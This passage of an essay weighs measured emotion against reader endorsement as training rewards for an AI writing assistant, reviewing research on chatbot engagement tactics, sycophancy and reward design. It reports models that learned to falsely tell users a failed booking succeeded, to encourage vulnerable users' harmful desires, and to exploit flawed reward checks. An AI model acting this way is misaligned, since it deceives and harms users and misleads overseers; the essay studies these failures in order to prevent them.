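| Complains that it didn't get an answer | 1.46 | 60.2 |
| Asks whether the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 47.9 |
| Begs the user not to leave | 0.93 | 70.0 |

In an experiment with 1,160 people, the promise of one more thing raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 points out of 100, while enjoyment stayed at about 57, so enjoyment doesn't explain why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing after one of the five tactics. In three quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were only being polite. An operator that counted these extra messages as approval would have been wrong about most of them.

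Begging and grabbing prolonged the conversation but also made people want to quit the app, so they are good examples of tactics that produce a momentary response people don't endorse. The promise of one more thing is harder to interpret. It was by far the most effective tactic, and people rated it as more manipulative than the neutral reply, yet it made them no more inclined to quit. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that people miss what is wrong with it because its tone is polite. But people may instead notice the trick and not mind, just as many readers don't mind a cliffhanger, which also works on curiosity. The people who gave these ratings had only read about the exchange, so they couldn't report how it felt to stay longer than they had meant to.

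### Approval and regret in conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, come closer to measuring regret. They used AI classifiers to check 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025 for three risks: that the user would come away with false beliefs, would adopt moral judgements that weren't really their own, or would act against their own values. Severe risks were rare. The most common, false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any kind were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8 percent.

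To learn what users thought of such conversations, the team examined a different set of more than 500,000 that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For each of the three risks, conversations where the risk was moderate or severe got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The pattern was similar across all subjects.

Some conversations also contained signs that the harm had happened. In roughly 270 of the 1.5 million (about 0.018 percent), someone acted against their own values. Typically, the user had sent a message to a romantic interest, a relative or a former partner that Claude had drafted or coached them to write. Many regretted it immediately and said things like "it wasn't me". In roughly 720 conversations (about 0.048 percent), someone adopted a false belief, for example that the police or intelligence agencies were watching them. Some of these users ended relationships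 or lost money because of it, but most went on believing and expressed no regret. The true numbers are probably higher, because people who regret a message don't always go back and tell the chatbot.

In the rated conversations, users who had acted against their values gave far fewer thumbs-up ratings than average, while those who had adopted false beliefs gave more. The first result is partly circular, because the classifiers often recognized a harmful action by the user's regret, and people who regret following a chatbot's advice will rate it badly. The contrast between the two groups is more informative. People who sent a message soon saw its effect when the recipient rejected or blocked them, whereas people who believed that the police were watching them got no such correction.

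If a donor never learns that a charity made up the deadline in its letter, her satisfaction two weeks later would not show that she endorses the letter.

The regretted messages are the best evidence about writing assistants in particular, because an assistant wrote them for someone to send. But the data record only the senders' regret, not what the former partners and relatives thought of the messages they received.

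Sharma and colleagues don't know how the same users would have rated more careful answers, so they can't be sure that people preferred the risky ones. They also tested whether a reward model had the same bias as the users' ratings. For each of 360 prompts designed to get a model to take over the user's judgement, they generated 32 answers and used one of Anthropic's reward models to select among them. Selecting from more answers didn't make the winning answer much more or less likely to take over the user's judgement. The reward model, which Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, therefore didn't show the users' apparent preference for risky answers, but it didn't correct the problem either.

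### What happens when approval becomes the reward

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) asked what a model would learn if some people approved of answers that harmed them. They trained a small language model, Llama 3 8B, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model had to book a trip, but its booking tool failed. The simulated users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip.

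In another setting, the model played a therapist. Simulated users who were gullible or overdependent approved when it encouraged a harmful desire, such as returning to drugs, while independent users disapproved. The model learned to use details in users' backgrounds to tell the two groups apart. Even when only 2 percent of users were gullible, it encouraged their harmful desires while still giving everyone else sensible advice.

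An average rating would barely register this. Suppose that 98 percent of users approve of sensible advice 70 percent of the time. The other 2 percent approve of it only 30 percent of the time, but approve of harmful encouragement 90 percent of the time. If the model gives everyone sensible advice, its approval rate is

$$0.98 \times 70 + 0.02 \times 30 = 69.2 \text{ percent}.$$

If it encourages the gullible users, the rate rises to

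$$0.98 \times 70 + 0.02 \times 90 = 70.4 \text{ percent}.$$

The operator sees a small improvement. A charity whose assistant adapts each letter to the donor's history could target people in this way without anyone there intending it, which isn't possible when everyone gets the same letter.

The experiment doesn't show how often real people approve of things that harm them, because Williams and colleagues chose how their simulated users would respond. They considered it plausible that a small minority of users are as gullible as the ones they simulated. Some evidence about real users came later. Five months after the paper appeared, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered users. It had trained the update partly on users' ratings, and soon withdrew it. Ratings of Claude then suggested that real users sometimes approve of answers that put them at risk.

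OpenAI's case is weaker evidence of users changing their minds than it first seems. Users who tried the update before its release liked it, and OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for flattery. But neither of the company's two accounts reports what those users thought later. They may have changed their minds, or other people may have disliked the update from the start. Still, OpenAI interpreted the episode as a conflict between the short and the long term. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

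Training a model to sound kind can also make it less reliable, even if the training uses no ratings. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, took 3,667 exchanges between people and chatbots and rewrote the chatbots' replies to sound warmer while keeping the same content. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten exchanges and tested them on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions. *Nature* has since published the work, according to the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want* (2026).

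On average, the warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief and to 11.9 points when the user sounded sad. Two models trained on cold versions of the same replies stayed about as accurate as before or improved, so training itself did not cause the extra errors.

Ibrahim and colleagues measured accuracy and didn't ask anyone how they felt about the answers later. Their results matter here because someone who learns that a kind reply contained bad medical advice will probably stop being glad of it. The rewritten replies were supposed to keep their content, so the models seem to have picked up the errors along with the tone. If the same happens in drafting, an operator that trains its assistant to write with more compassion could end up with letters that get the facts of the flood wrong. The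 charity wouldn't want those errors, and nobody could detect them by checking whether readers cried.

### Preferred explanations and useful ones

People can also prefer the less useful text when nobody is trying to move them. In *It Matters How You Say It*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) had 98 people judge whether 40 claims were true, such as the claim that Phil Knight founded the sportswear company ASICS. They could ask for a hint before settling on an answer. The hints came in eight styles, including a direct statement of the key fact, a step-by-step explanation, a set of probing questions, and the key fact amid loosely related background.

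Step-by-step explanations raised accuracy by 21.6 percentage points, but people ranked them third. They liked hints with added background best, and found the hints quick and uncomplicated. Those hints raised accuracy by about 10 points, too little to rule out chance.

This result is also a problem for supporters of reflective endorsement. People learned after every claim whether they had been right, and they ranked the styles at the end of the session. They had time to reflect and some relevant information, but still didn't favor the hints that had helped them most. They may have been judging something else, such as how pleasant the session had been.

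The evidence is weak, however. Each style came with its own five claims, so some styles may have done better because their claims were easier to judge with a hint. The step-by-step explanations were also not significantly more or less popular than three other styles, including the direct statements. The paper is inconsistent about which style helped most, and names the direct statements in one passage. It shows that popularity is a poor guide to usefulness, but not that people disliked the most useful hints.

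### When the first response is a good guide

People often go on valuing what they liked at first. In *"I Know What I Like"* (2008), Andrea Halpern and colleagues asked people with Alzheimer's disease, and others of a similar age, which paintings they preferred from a set of art postcards, then asked again two weeks later. The patients' preferences were about as stable as everyone else's. They didn't remember the pictures, so they can't have been repeating an earlier opinion, and the paintings must have appealed to them afresh in much the same way. For an operator, this suggests that someone's first response to a work of art can predict their later response. It doesn't show what people would think after reflection, because the patients responded the second time as if they hadn't seen the pictures before.

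Barbara Fredrickson and Daniel Kahneman found a close connection between momentary feelings and later judgements of films. In *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes* (1993), 32 people watched pleasant and unpleasant clips, rated their feelings from moment to moment, and judged each clip as a whole when it ended. How long a clip lasted hardly affected the overall judgement, which depended mostly on a few moments. Psychologists call a simple version of this the peak–end rule,

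$$E \approx \frac{p + f}{2},$$

where $E$ is the overall judgement, $p$ is the strongest feeling during the experience and $f$ is the feeling at the end.

This rule could help an operator that measures emotion. Suppose readers rate how much they enjoy being moved by each page of two ten-page stories, from 0 to 10. The first story scores 5 on every page, totalling 50. The second scores 2 on eight pages, then 9 and 8 on the last two, totalling 33. An operator that rewards the total will choose the first story, but the rule predicts that readers will rate the first 5 overall and the second 8.5. Some of the disagreement between momentary reactions and later judgements may come from adding up the reactions in the wrong way. However, Fredrickson and Kahneman's viewers reported their own feelings, and a sensor might not have tracked them as well. The viewers also judged how pleasant the clips were,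 and a reader can find a story pleasant without thinking it was right to move her in that way.

Measured emotion also matched preference in the facial-feedback experiment with sketches, where people smiled more at the trained model's drawings and preferred them. Even ratings of chatbots are often right. OpenAI still considers a thumbs-down useful because it usually means something went wrong.

Approval in the moment is likely to mislead when it depends on something the person doesn't know. The simulated traveller couldn't see that the booking had failed, and someone who gets a warm but false answer can't see the error. By contrast, someone judging a painting, a film clip or a sketch can see nearly everything that matters.

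Twitter users could see that a tweet was angry, and people saying goodbye knew the chatbot was begging them to stay, so missing information doesn't explain either case. The mistake was to treat their reactions as approval. People reply to things that annoy them, and they send extra messages to be polite. Asking them on the spot, rather than two weeks later, would have revealed much of this.

### From chatbots to letters and stories

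The letter with the invented deadline has both problems. Panic makes a donor sweat whether or not she likes the letter, so the reading doesn't show which is true. Even if the operator asked her on the spot, she might say she was glad of the warning, because she doesn't know it is false. Readings taken during such a letter are therefore likely to be a poor guide to what donors would think if they knew the facts.

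An honest letter about the ruined kitchen hides much less from the donor. She still can't know how the charity will use her money, and a later report may make her more or less pleased with her gift. That change of mind would mostly be about the charity's work rather than the writing.

For the story about the dying parent, the research on paintings and films is more relevant than the research on chatbots. Readers know that the story is fiction, and they don't have to do anything afterwards. It also doesn't endorse their views on the police or praise their business plan, so the evidence about flattery hardly applies unless the assistant adapts the story to each reader's opinion of themselves. If readers say they loved the story when they finish it, most will probably still say so a week later. A sensor may misjudge their first response, because people frown at films that move them, and waiting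 a week won't correct that error.

The size of the gap doesn't carry over to other settings. We can't use a difference of 0.18 standard deviations in how much people want a political tweet to predict how many donors will regret a gift. The people in these studies were also unusual. Milli and colleagues recruited online workers who used Twitter several times a week, and the ratings of Claude came only from users who chose to press a button.

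The gap may be larger with a writing assistant than on Twitter, because Twitter's algorithm could only choose among tweets that people had already written. An assistant can write whatever raises its score, including things that no fundraiser would have thought of, and training will find them if they exist. The simulated therapist gave almost entirely sensible advice at first but began to encourage harmful behaviour within a few rounds of training. So even if readers' reactions correlate with their later judgements for letters that people wrote, the correlation may not hold for letters by an assistant that has learned to produce those reactions.

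## Whether a reader's later judgement can be trusted

A reader's answer to a survey is also a measurement and can be wrong. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. They repeated six of the comparisons twice in every session, for up to five sessions within about two weeks. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, more often when the choice was difficult. Some people also took fewer facts about the patients into account as the sessions went on, so a later answer isn't always more considered.

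Suppose that every reader of the flood letter has a settled opinion, but 10 percent of survey answers are wrong at random. If the operator asks twice, $2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 18$ percent of readers will give two different answers although nobody has changed their mind. Averaging over many readers removes most of this random error. The more serious objections to reflective endorsement are that some errors may push readers in the same direction, or that the later judgement may not be the right standard.

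### Answers that the question creates

People often have no opinion about a letter until someone asks for one, and then they form one from whatever comes to mind. Kanwal and Tran cite evidence that people's preferences depend on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them, and on the order of survey questions. If an operator first asks a donor whether she is generous, she will probably say she is happier with the letter.

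She has also already given $50. After choosing between two things, people tend to value the one they chose more and the one they rejected less. Kanwal and Tran report that this happens most when the original preference was weak or uncertain, as it would be for a charity the donor had barely heard of. She may therefore be glad two weeks later because she gave, since the alternative is to admit that a letter panicked her into it.

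The operator can measure this effect. It could have a paid panel read the letter, let a random half donate straight away, and make the others wait until they have answered the survey. If 85 percent of the first group and 70 percent of the second are glad that the letter moved them, the chance to donate before the survey accounts for about 15 percentage points. The operator could also word the question differently for random groups. The percentages will vary, but if one letter beats another under every wording, the operator can trust the ranking.

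An opinion that someone forms in response to a question can still be a good one. Jurors have no opinion about the defendant before the trial, and we don't distrust their verdict for that reason. Booth thought readers' judgements improved as they talked to each other. The quality of an opinion depends on the information readers had when they formed it, which the operator partly controls. But any wording of the question will influence the answer, so the operator has to defend its wording as fair.

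### When the text changes the judge

A reader can also approve of a text because it changed them. For example, some people who adopted false beliefs while talking with Claude never regretted it.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) built a mathematical model of this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Engineers usually assume that a person has one fixed reward function, which scores everything an AI system does. In the paper's model, the reward function depends on the person's cognitive state, which includes their preferences, beliefs and moods, and the system's actions can change that state.

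In the simplest example, Bob is either in his natural state or a conspiracy theorist. At each step, a system can show him conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state or keeps him there. In his natural state, Bob rates being shown conspiracy theories −100 and being left alone 10. As a conspiracy theorist, he rates being shown them 100 and being left alone −100. If he starts in his natural state, the totals over three steps are as follows.

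| Whose scores count | System always shows conspiracy theories | System does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at the start | −300 | 30 |
| Bob at each step | 100 | 30 |
| Bob at the end | 300 | 30 |

A system that maximizes Bob's approval at the end will convert him, and he will be sincerely grateful. Carroll and colleagues say that scoring this way gives a system "carte blanche" to influence people. Reflective endorsement works the same way, since the reader judges the text afterwards. Scoring each step by Bob's feelings at the time, which is closer to measured emotion, leads to the same result when there are at least three steps.

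One remedy is to use the initial Bob's scores, which protects him here. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first learns his preferences, showing him more will score 300 and leaving him alone −300, so the system will keep him as he is and pull him back if he begins to have doubts. Using the initial scores doesn't guarantee that a system leaves people alone, either. In another example, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that serves his original ambition talks him into writing poetry and keeps him at it while he is miserable.

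Carroll and colleagues then give a second example with the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but once she has exercised she is glad of it and wants more. Most people will side with the initial Bob and the later Diana. Since the numbers are identical, no rule that uses only the numbers can get both cases right. Always siding with the later self would mean approving of Bob's conversion, and always siding with the initial self would rule out nudging Diana.

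These are toy examples, with numbers chosen to make the point. A single fundraising letter is unlikely to turn anyone into a different person, but a weekly newsletter might do so over several years. If the charity's assistant wrote one, it could lead readers to care about flood victims they used to ignore, or convince them that every other charity is corrupt. Either way, most of those who kept reading would say they were glad they subscribed.

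### How the reader came to approve

The difference between the two newsletters seems to be how they changed their readers. The philosopher John Christman made this kind of history part of his theory of autonomy, or self-government. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the three conditions that Christman said in 1991 a desire must meet to be autonomous.

1. The person didn't resist the development of the desire while paying attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if they had paid attention.
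2. Nothing that inhibits self-reflection explains this lack of resistance.
3. The person's reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

A reader who learns that the newsletter changed her through accurate reports from flooded towns probably wouldn't have resisted the change, but one who learns that the assistant made up the scandals at other charities probably would have. Christman later revised the test. *Beyond History* (Weimer, 2009) describes the new criterion as whether the person would feel alienated from the attitude after sustained reflection on how it came about. This version is easier to use in a survey. People can seldom trace where their attitudes came from, but an operator is unusually well placed to apply the test because it may have a record of every draft and score that shaped the newsletter.

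Weimer objects that people answer this question with the minds they have now. He considers "psychological twins", two people with identical minds. One grew up in the ordinary way, and brainwashers implanted everything in the other's mind. If they also implanted approval of brainwashing, the victim will feel no alienation on hearing the whole story. A newsletter could do something similar on a small scale by persuading its readers that a good cause excuses making a few things up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) makes the general point that manipulation can taint people's reflective judgements as much as the desires they are judging, and that checking each judgement with a higher one leads to an infinite regress.

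The 1991 version partly avoids this, because it asks whether the person would have resisted while the change was happening. An operator could explain the newsletter's methods to people who have read three issues and ask whether they want to continue, instead of waiting until they have read 150. But some readers will have changed by the third issue. Weimer thinks autonomy depends on the actual history, including whether it involved coercion or manipulation. To apply this view, the operator would have to know which methods are manipulative, and philosophers haven't agreed on that.

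In the meantime, when a text tries to persuade, an operator should give readers' later regret more weight than their approval. Readers who are converted by a newsletter approve of it as a result, whereas those who regret reading it after learning the facts do so despite its influence.

A good history isn't always enough, either. Weimer recounts Mele's example of Alice, an addiction specialist who deliberately makes herself addicted to heroin to study the addiction. When she decides the experiment is too dangerous, she can't get rid of her desire for the drug. She approved of how the desire began but no longer controls it. Readers who happily sign up for a gripping serial and later find they can't stop reading are in a much milder version of her position, so the operator should also ask whether they feel able to stop.

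### Books that change what readers value

An experience can change people's values without tricking them. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul describes experiences that people can't evaluate in advance. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, an experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches people something they could learn only by having it, such as the taste of durian, and personally transformative if it also changes their core values or preferences. Paul imagines someone who can become a vampire. All her friends have done it and say they would never go back, but becoming a vampire may be what makes people enjoy being one.

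Books occasionally change what a reader values. Suppose a story about a dying parent leads a reader to leave her job and look after her father. Before reading it, she put her career first and would have been horrified by that choice. A year later she is grateful. Neither judgement is neutral, because she didn't know beforehand what caring for him would be like, and she now has values that the story helped to give her.

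Economists and lawyers face this problem when they evaluate nudges, which are small changes in how someone presents a choice, such as putting the fruit first in a cafeteria. They usually ask whether a nudge makes people better off by their own judgement. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, separates cases where people already have clear preferences from cases where they lack self-control. He finds the test ambiguous in a third group, where people would be content with the result of more than one nudge or where the nudge itself shapes what they later prefer. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, reach the same conclusion about life-changing decisions, because people might be happy whichever way they go. If the reader had never seen the story, she might now be equally pleased with her promotion.

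Few texts change the values by which a reader later judges them. A donor who already wanted to help flood victims before a fundraising letter arrived, and then learns that its deadline was false, changes her beliefs rather than her values. A reader who wanted to stop at eleven and was still reading at two has a problem of self-control. In both cases the later judgement is a reasonable guide. It is least reliable for the most ambitious fiction, which can change the reader's values.

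One reply is to require the approval of both selves. Carroll and colleagues considered a cautious standard of this kind, under which a system may act only if no version of the person would rather it did nothing. This protects Bob, because his natural self prefers inaction to everything else. But it also leaves Diana on the couch and would have kept the story from the reader.

Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, looks for a less restrictive test and combines the values of a person's different selves. In its simplest form, the combined value is

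$$w\,u_{\text{before}} + (1-w)\,u_{\text{after}},$$

where $u$ is how much better or worse each self thinks the outcome is than the alternative, and $w$ is the weight of the earlier self. If the reader would have rated her new life 6 points worse than her old one, and now rates it 4 points better, the story passes only if the earlier self has less than 40 percent of the weight. This allows growth without letting the later self decide everything. However, it requires that a point mean the same to both selves, and somebody has to choose $w$.

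Paul suggests that people facing a transformative choice ask whether they want to discover who they would become. Readers can answer that question before they start a book. Someone who picks up a serious novel about death often hopes that it will affect her, and has accepted some risk of change. Her earlier judgement therefore counts, even though she can't yet understand the result well enough to approve of it. But she may have expected the novel to make her cry for an evening, not to lead her to resign from her job.

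### Feelings that readers disown

Some readers will enjoy a tear-jerker and then deny it. Pierre Bourdieu argued in *Distinction* (1979) that people use their tastes to mark their social position, partly by looking down on easy pleasures. A literature student who wept at the mother's farewell may tell the operator that the scene was too sentimental. If the operator trusts such answers, it will train its assistant to write what people like to be seen reading.

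Survey researchers can protect respondents from embarrassment by having each reader secretly toss a coin. The reader answers "yes, I was glad it made me cry" on heads and tells the truth on tails. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is truthful, but the operator can still estimate the share of readers who were glad. If $p$ is that share, the share who say yes will be $0.5 + 0.5p$, so 70 percent saying yes would mean that 40 percent were glad.

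Using a coin flip to disguise readers' answers doesn't help when they are embarrassed to admit something to themselves. In *The Woody Allen Puzzle*, Killmister discusses people who knowingly act on desires and fears they consider unreasonable. Someone may think a Twinkie is disgusting, want one anyway, and see eating Twinkies as part of who they are. Killmister distinguishes finding an attitude reasonable from accepting it as a reason to act. Theories that treat endorsement as a single thing overlook that a person can accept an attitude as a reason to act without finding it reasonable.

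The operator should therefore ask the reader whether the feeling suited the story and whether she is happy to read stories for that feeling. A fan of melodrama may say no to the first question and yes to the second, and for fiction the second answer seems the better guide to what she wants. For the flood letter, the operator should go by the first answer, because a donor shouldn't get a false deadline even if she enjoys feeling panicked. If a reader answers no to both, the operator can't tell whether she has reconsidered the story or just looks down on that kind of fiction.

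### Readers who don't answer

Considered judgements take work, and most people won't do much of it. Keswani and colleagues paid $12 an hour, yet of the 1,227 participants who passed their attention checks, only 404 completed at least three sessions and 132 completed all five. An operator that emails donors two weeks after a letter will probably get a lower response rate.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 donors reply and 90 are glad. Endorsement among those who replied is 90 percent, but the other 900 could all be resentful or all be glad, so the true figure for all donors could be anywhere from 9 to 99 percent. Sending more emails won't help much if the same kind of people keep replying. It is better to pick 100 of the donors who didn't reply at random and pay them enough that nearly all answer. If half of them are glad, the estimate for all 1,000 donors is $0.1 \times 90 + 0.9 \times 50 = 54$ percent.

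Even readers who answer may not know themselves well enough to judge reliably. Christman acknowledges in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* that a theory of autonomy based on self-reflection seems to assume more self-knowledge than most people can achieve.

Readers could instead steer an assistant by choosing what to read, but this takes effort too. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) presents a theoretical model in which a user's deliberate side decides whether to start something and her impulsive side decides how long to continue. The system is built to maximize the time she spends. If a thriller holds her for three hours and a quiet story for one, the system will offer thrillers unless she turns down more than two-thirds of them, including some she would have enjoyed. Turning them down benefits her only if she is thinking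 far enough ahead.

Shirali finds that a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click with no other benefit, can greatly reduce this burden, because it lets people express disapproval without leaving. An assistant's operator could put a button marked "no more like this" at the end of each story. But Shirali's model is built on the assumption that users know what is good for them, and readers would click without knowing how the text was made. The operator could therefore use the clicks to choose which texts to ask a paid sample about, but not to replace the sample's answers.

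### Approval as paternalism

If readers love a melodrama but later disapprove of it, and the operator therefore stops its assistant from writing more, the operator seems to be treating them like children. The strength of this objection depends on whether the operator is interfering with readers' means or their ends. In a blog post, *Nudging for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew explains that nudging people towards healthy food when they already want to eat well is paternalist only about means, because it leaves their goals alone. Removing the false deadline is at most paternalism about means, since the donor wants her money to help, but replacing melodrama with something more respectable interferes with what the reader wanted.

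The operator needs a standard for calling the melodrama a mistake. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, the inventors of nudging, judged choices by people's "purified" preferences, the ones they would have without errors of reasoning. But *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* (Hausman, 2022) argues that this conflicts with behavioural economics' finding that people have no stable ranking of their options. The reader may therefore have no true preference between the melodrama and the quiet story.

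Defenders of endorsement can reply that choosing any reward means making some decision for readers. An operator that maximizes arousal overrides a reader who said she wanted to stop, while endorsement at least uses readers' own opinions. This is a good answer when the same person both enjoys a story and disapproves of it, but training applies one group's opinions to another. If 60 percent of a panel disapprove of a melodrama and 40 percent are delighted by it, an assistant trained to please the majority will stop writing such stories, and future readers who would have been delighted won't get the choice.

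*Behavioral welfare economics* argues for humility and for respecting people's choices by default. For a writing assistant, that could mean writing melodrama for anyone who asks and telling readers what they are getting. The operator would restrict a text over readers' later disapproval only if it misled them or pushed them into doing something, but would still have to decide what to do about the serial that readers can't put down, since they chose it and nobody misled them.

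### Judges from outside

When a text may have changed the standards its reader judges it by, other readers can provide a comparison. Carroll and colleagues consider scoring a system by the preferences people would have had without it. Nobody can observe those preferences in someone who has read the newsletter, but the charity could send it to a random half of the people who sign up and, a year later, show both groups the same account of its contents and methods. If 85 percent of its readers approve and only 40 percent of the others do, the newsletter has probably changed its readers' standards. The gap doesn't show whose standards are better, because the people who never received the newsletter may be like Diana before she exercised.

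The operator could add judges with relevant experience, such as people who have lived through a flood or nursed a parent. They can spot a false portrayal that other readers find moving. But they also have their own values, so a panel of carers might be too quick to praise a story that persuades readers to go home and care for their parents.

These replies leave much unresolved in the case of the reader who left her job. If the operator tells her how the assistant chose the scene that moved her, she may say that she doesn't care, and disclosure can't establish whether that is wisdom or the story's influence. The same indifference would let her pass Christman's later test. Requiring her earlier self's approval would give a veto to someone who had never looked after anybody, and weighting the two selves would still leave a dispute over how much each should count. A panel can judge whether the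 story is honest about caring for a dying parent, but not whether she should have given up her career.

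## Training a model to tell craft from exploitation

Few texts lead anyone to give up a career. In most of an assistant's work, the operator more simply wants letters that describe ruined kitchens vividly and accurately, without invented deadlines. Measured emotion and reader endorsement both have known faults as rewards. The operator could combine them, collect better endorsement ratings, or keep the emotion sensors out of training.

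### Adding arousal to endorsement

The simplest design gives every draft a single score,

$$S = a + we,$$

where $a$ is predicted arousal, $e$ is the predicted share of readers who will endorse the letter, and $w$ is a weight that the operator chooses. It needs a reward model for each quantity. Here is an invented example, with arousal in standard deviations above an average letter.

| Letter | Arousal | Endorsement | Score if $w=1$ | Score if $w=2$ |
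|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a table of the damage | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.60 |
| B: an accurate account of one family's kitchen | 0.9 | 0.78 | 1.68 | 2.46 |
| C: the worst-hit family, presented as typical | 1.4 | 0.45 | 1.85 | 2.30 |
| D: a false midnight deadline | 1.8 | 0.30 | 2.10 | 2.40 |

Maximizing arousal selects D, and maximizing endorsement selects B. The weighted sum selects B only if $0.9 + 0.78w > 1.8 + 0.30w$, which requires an endorsement weight $w$ above $0.9/0.48 = 1.875$.

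Suppose the operator sets the weight at 2. Later, a stronger version of the assistant writes letter E, which says that a named child will sleep outdoors tonight unless the reader gives. Its arousal is 3.0 and its endorsement is 0.25, so it scores 3.5 and beats B. For B to outscore E, the operator would need a weight above $2.1/0.53$, or about 3.96.

The sum fails because endorsement can't exceed 1, while arousal has no fixed ceiling. At a weight of 2, a letter that nobody endorses still beats B once its arousal passes 2.46. A weak assistant seldom writes such extreme letters, but training can greatly change its writing, as it did for the chatbot that Wang and colleagues trained on a simulated mood. An operator therefore can't assume that later drafts will resemble the ones it used to choose the weight.

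A flawed score may be hard to detect from ordinary drafts. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a model produces two common outputs, each 49 percent of the time, and a rare one 2 percent of the time. The score gives 60 percent weight to acceptability and 40 percent to a spurious quality. It ranks the two common outputs correctly but scores the rare one highest, even though it is the least acceptable of the three. Someone who reads a handful of outputs probably won't see the rare one, but an operator that generates 100 and keeps the highest-scoring one will choose it about 87 percent of the time.

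Capping the reward for arousal would help. If the operator counts any arousal score above 1.0 as 1.0, letter B beats the other four at any weight above about 0.30. But the assistant then gets no extra reward for making a letter more moving once it reaches the cap, even when the flood was terrible enough to justify it.

The sum also never picks C. C beats D only at weights above 2.67, and by then B is ahead of both. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, explain that fixed weights can't reach some of the best available compromises between two goals. Missing C is no loss to the charity, because the letter is misleading, but the sum could miss an honest letter for the same reason. Lu and colleagues change the weights during training instead. On mathematics problems, this sometimes produced more accurate, shorter and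 clearer answers than fixed weights did. But one of their methods shifts effort towards the goals with the most potential for improvement. Since there is always room for more arousal, that method might keep raising the weight on arousal.

### Setting a minimum for endorsement

The operator can instead maximize arousal among letters with an endorsement of at least 0.75. Only B qualifies, so E is excluded however arousing it is. Any minimum above 0.45 and up to 0.78 also selects B. If the minimum is above 0.78, no letter qualifies, so the assistant must be able to return nothing.

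Training changes a model's general tendencies rather than choosing from a list, so engineers usually enforce a minimum through a weight that moves. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes the standard method. For the letters, the weight on endorsement after each round would be

$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \max\{0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(0.75 - \bar{e})\},$$

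where $\bar{e}$ is the average predicted endorsement of the latest drafts and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. If the assistant starts writing letters like E, average endorsement drops and the weight climbs until the assistant stops. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) works out a version for two learned rewards, one to maximize and one to keep above a threshold.

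Requiring a minimum average endorsement doesn't protect every reader, though. An assistant that writes B 94.4 percent of the time and E 5.6 percent of the time has an average endorsement of 0.75 and a higher average arousal than one that always writes B. Out of 100,000 donors, 5,600 would get the threat about the child. The operator therefore needs to check the average during training and also each draft before it goes out.

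In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) add a test at the end of training. They wanted to limit harmful chatbot answers, but the method would work for any average.

1. They set aside some of the prompts.
2. They train the model on the rest, under a deliberately strict version of the limit.
3. They run the trained model on the prompts they set aside and calculate how high its average harm could plausibly be.
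4. If that figure is over the limit, the procedure returns "no solution found" instead of a model, and the operator can keep using its old one.

The final test allowed a failure rate of 10 percent and found no failures in 30 trials. The guarantee assumes users' prompts will resemble those in training. It also relies on a learned model to judge harm, both in training and in the final test. If that model can't detect a false deadline, the test will miss it.

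Predicted endorsement has the same weakness. Suppose the endorsement model learned from letters that said "midnight", and the assistant writes letter F, which says "our window is closing" instead. The model predicts endorsement of 0.80 when the true figure is 0.20. If F's arousal is 2.5, F passes the minimum and beats B. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the general point that a reward model has to be reliable on the texts that optimization will lead to, as well as on the labelled texts it learned from.

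Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, calculate how quickly rare mistakes take over. Suppose that 1 percent of drafts pass the check when they shouldn't, and that these are more arousing than any honest draft. If the operator generates $N$ drafts and keeps the most arousing one that passes, it will choose a bad one with probability

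$$1 - 0.99^N.$$

If a check wrongly passes 1 percent of exploitative drafts, and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one such draft gets through is about 10 percent for 10 drafts, 63 percent for 100 and 99 percent for 500. An operator who generates enough drafts can therefore almost always find one that gets past even a highly accurate check.

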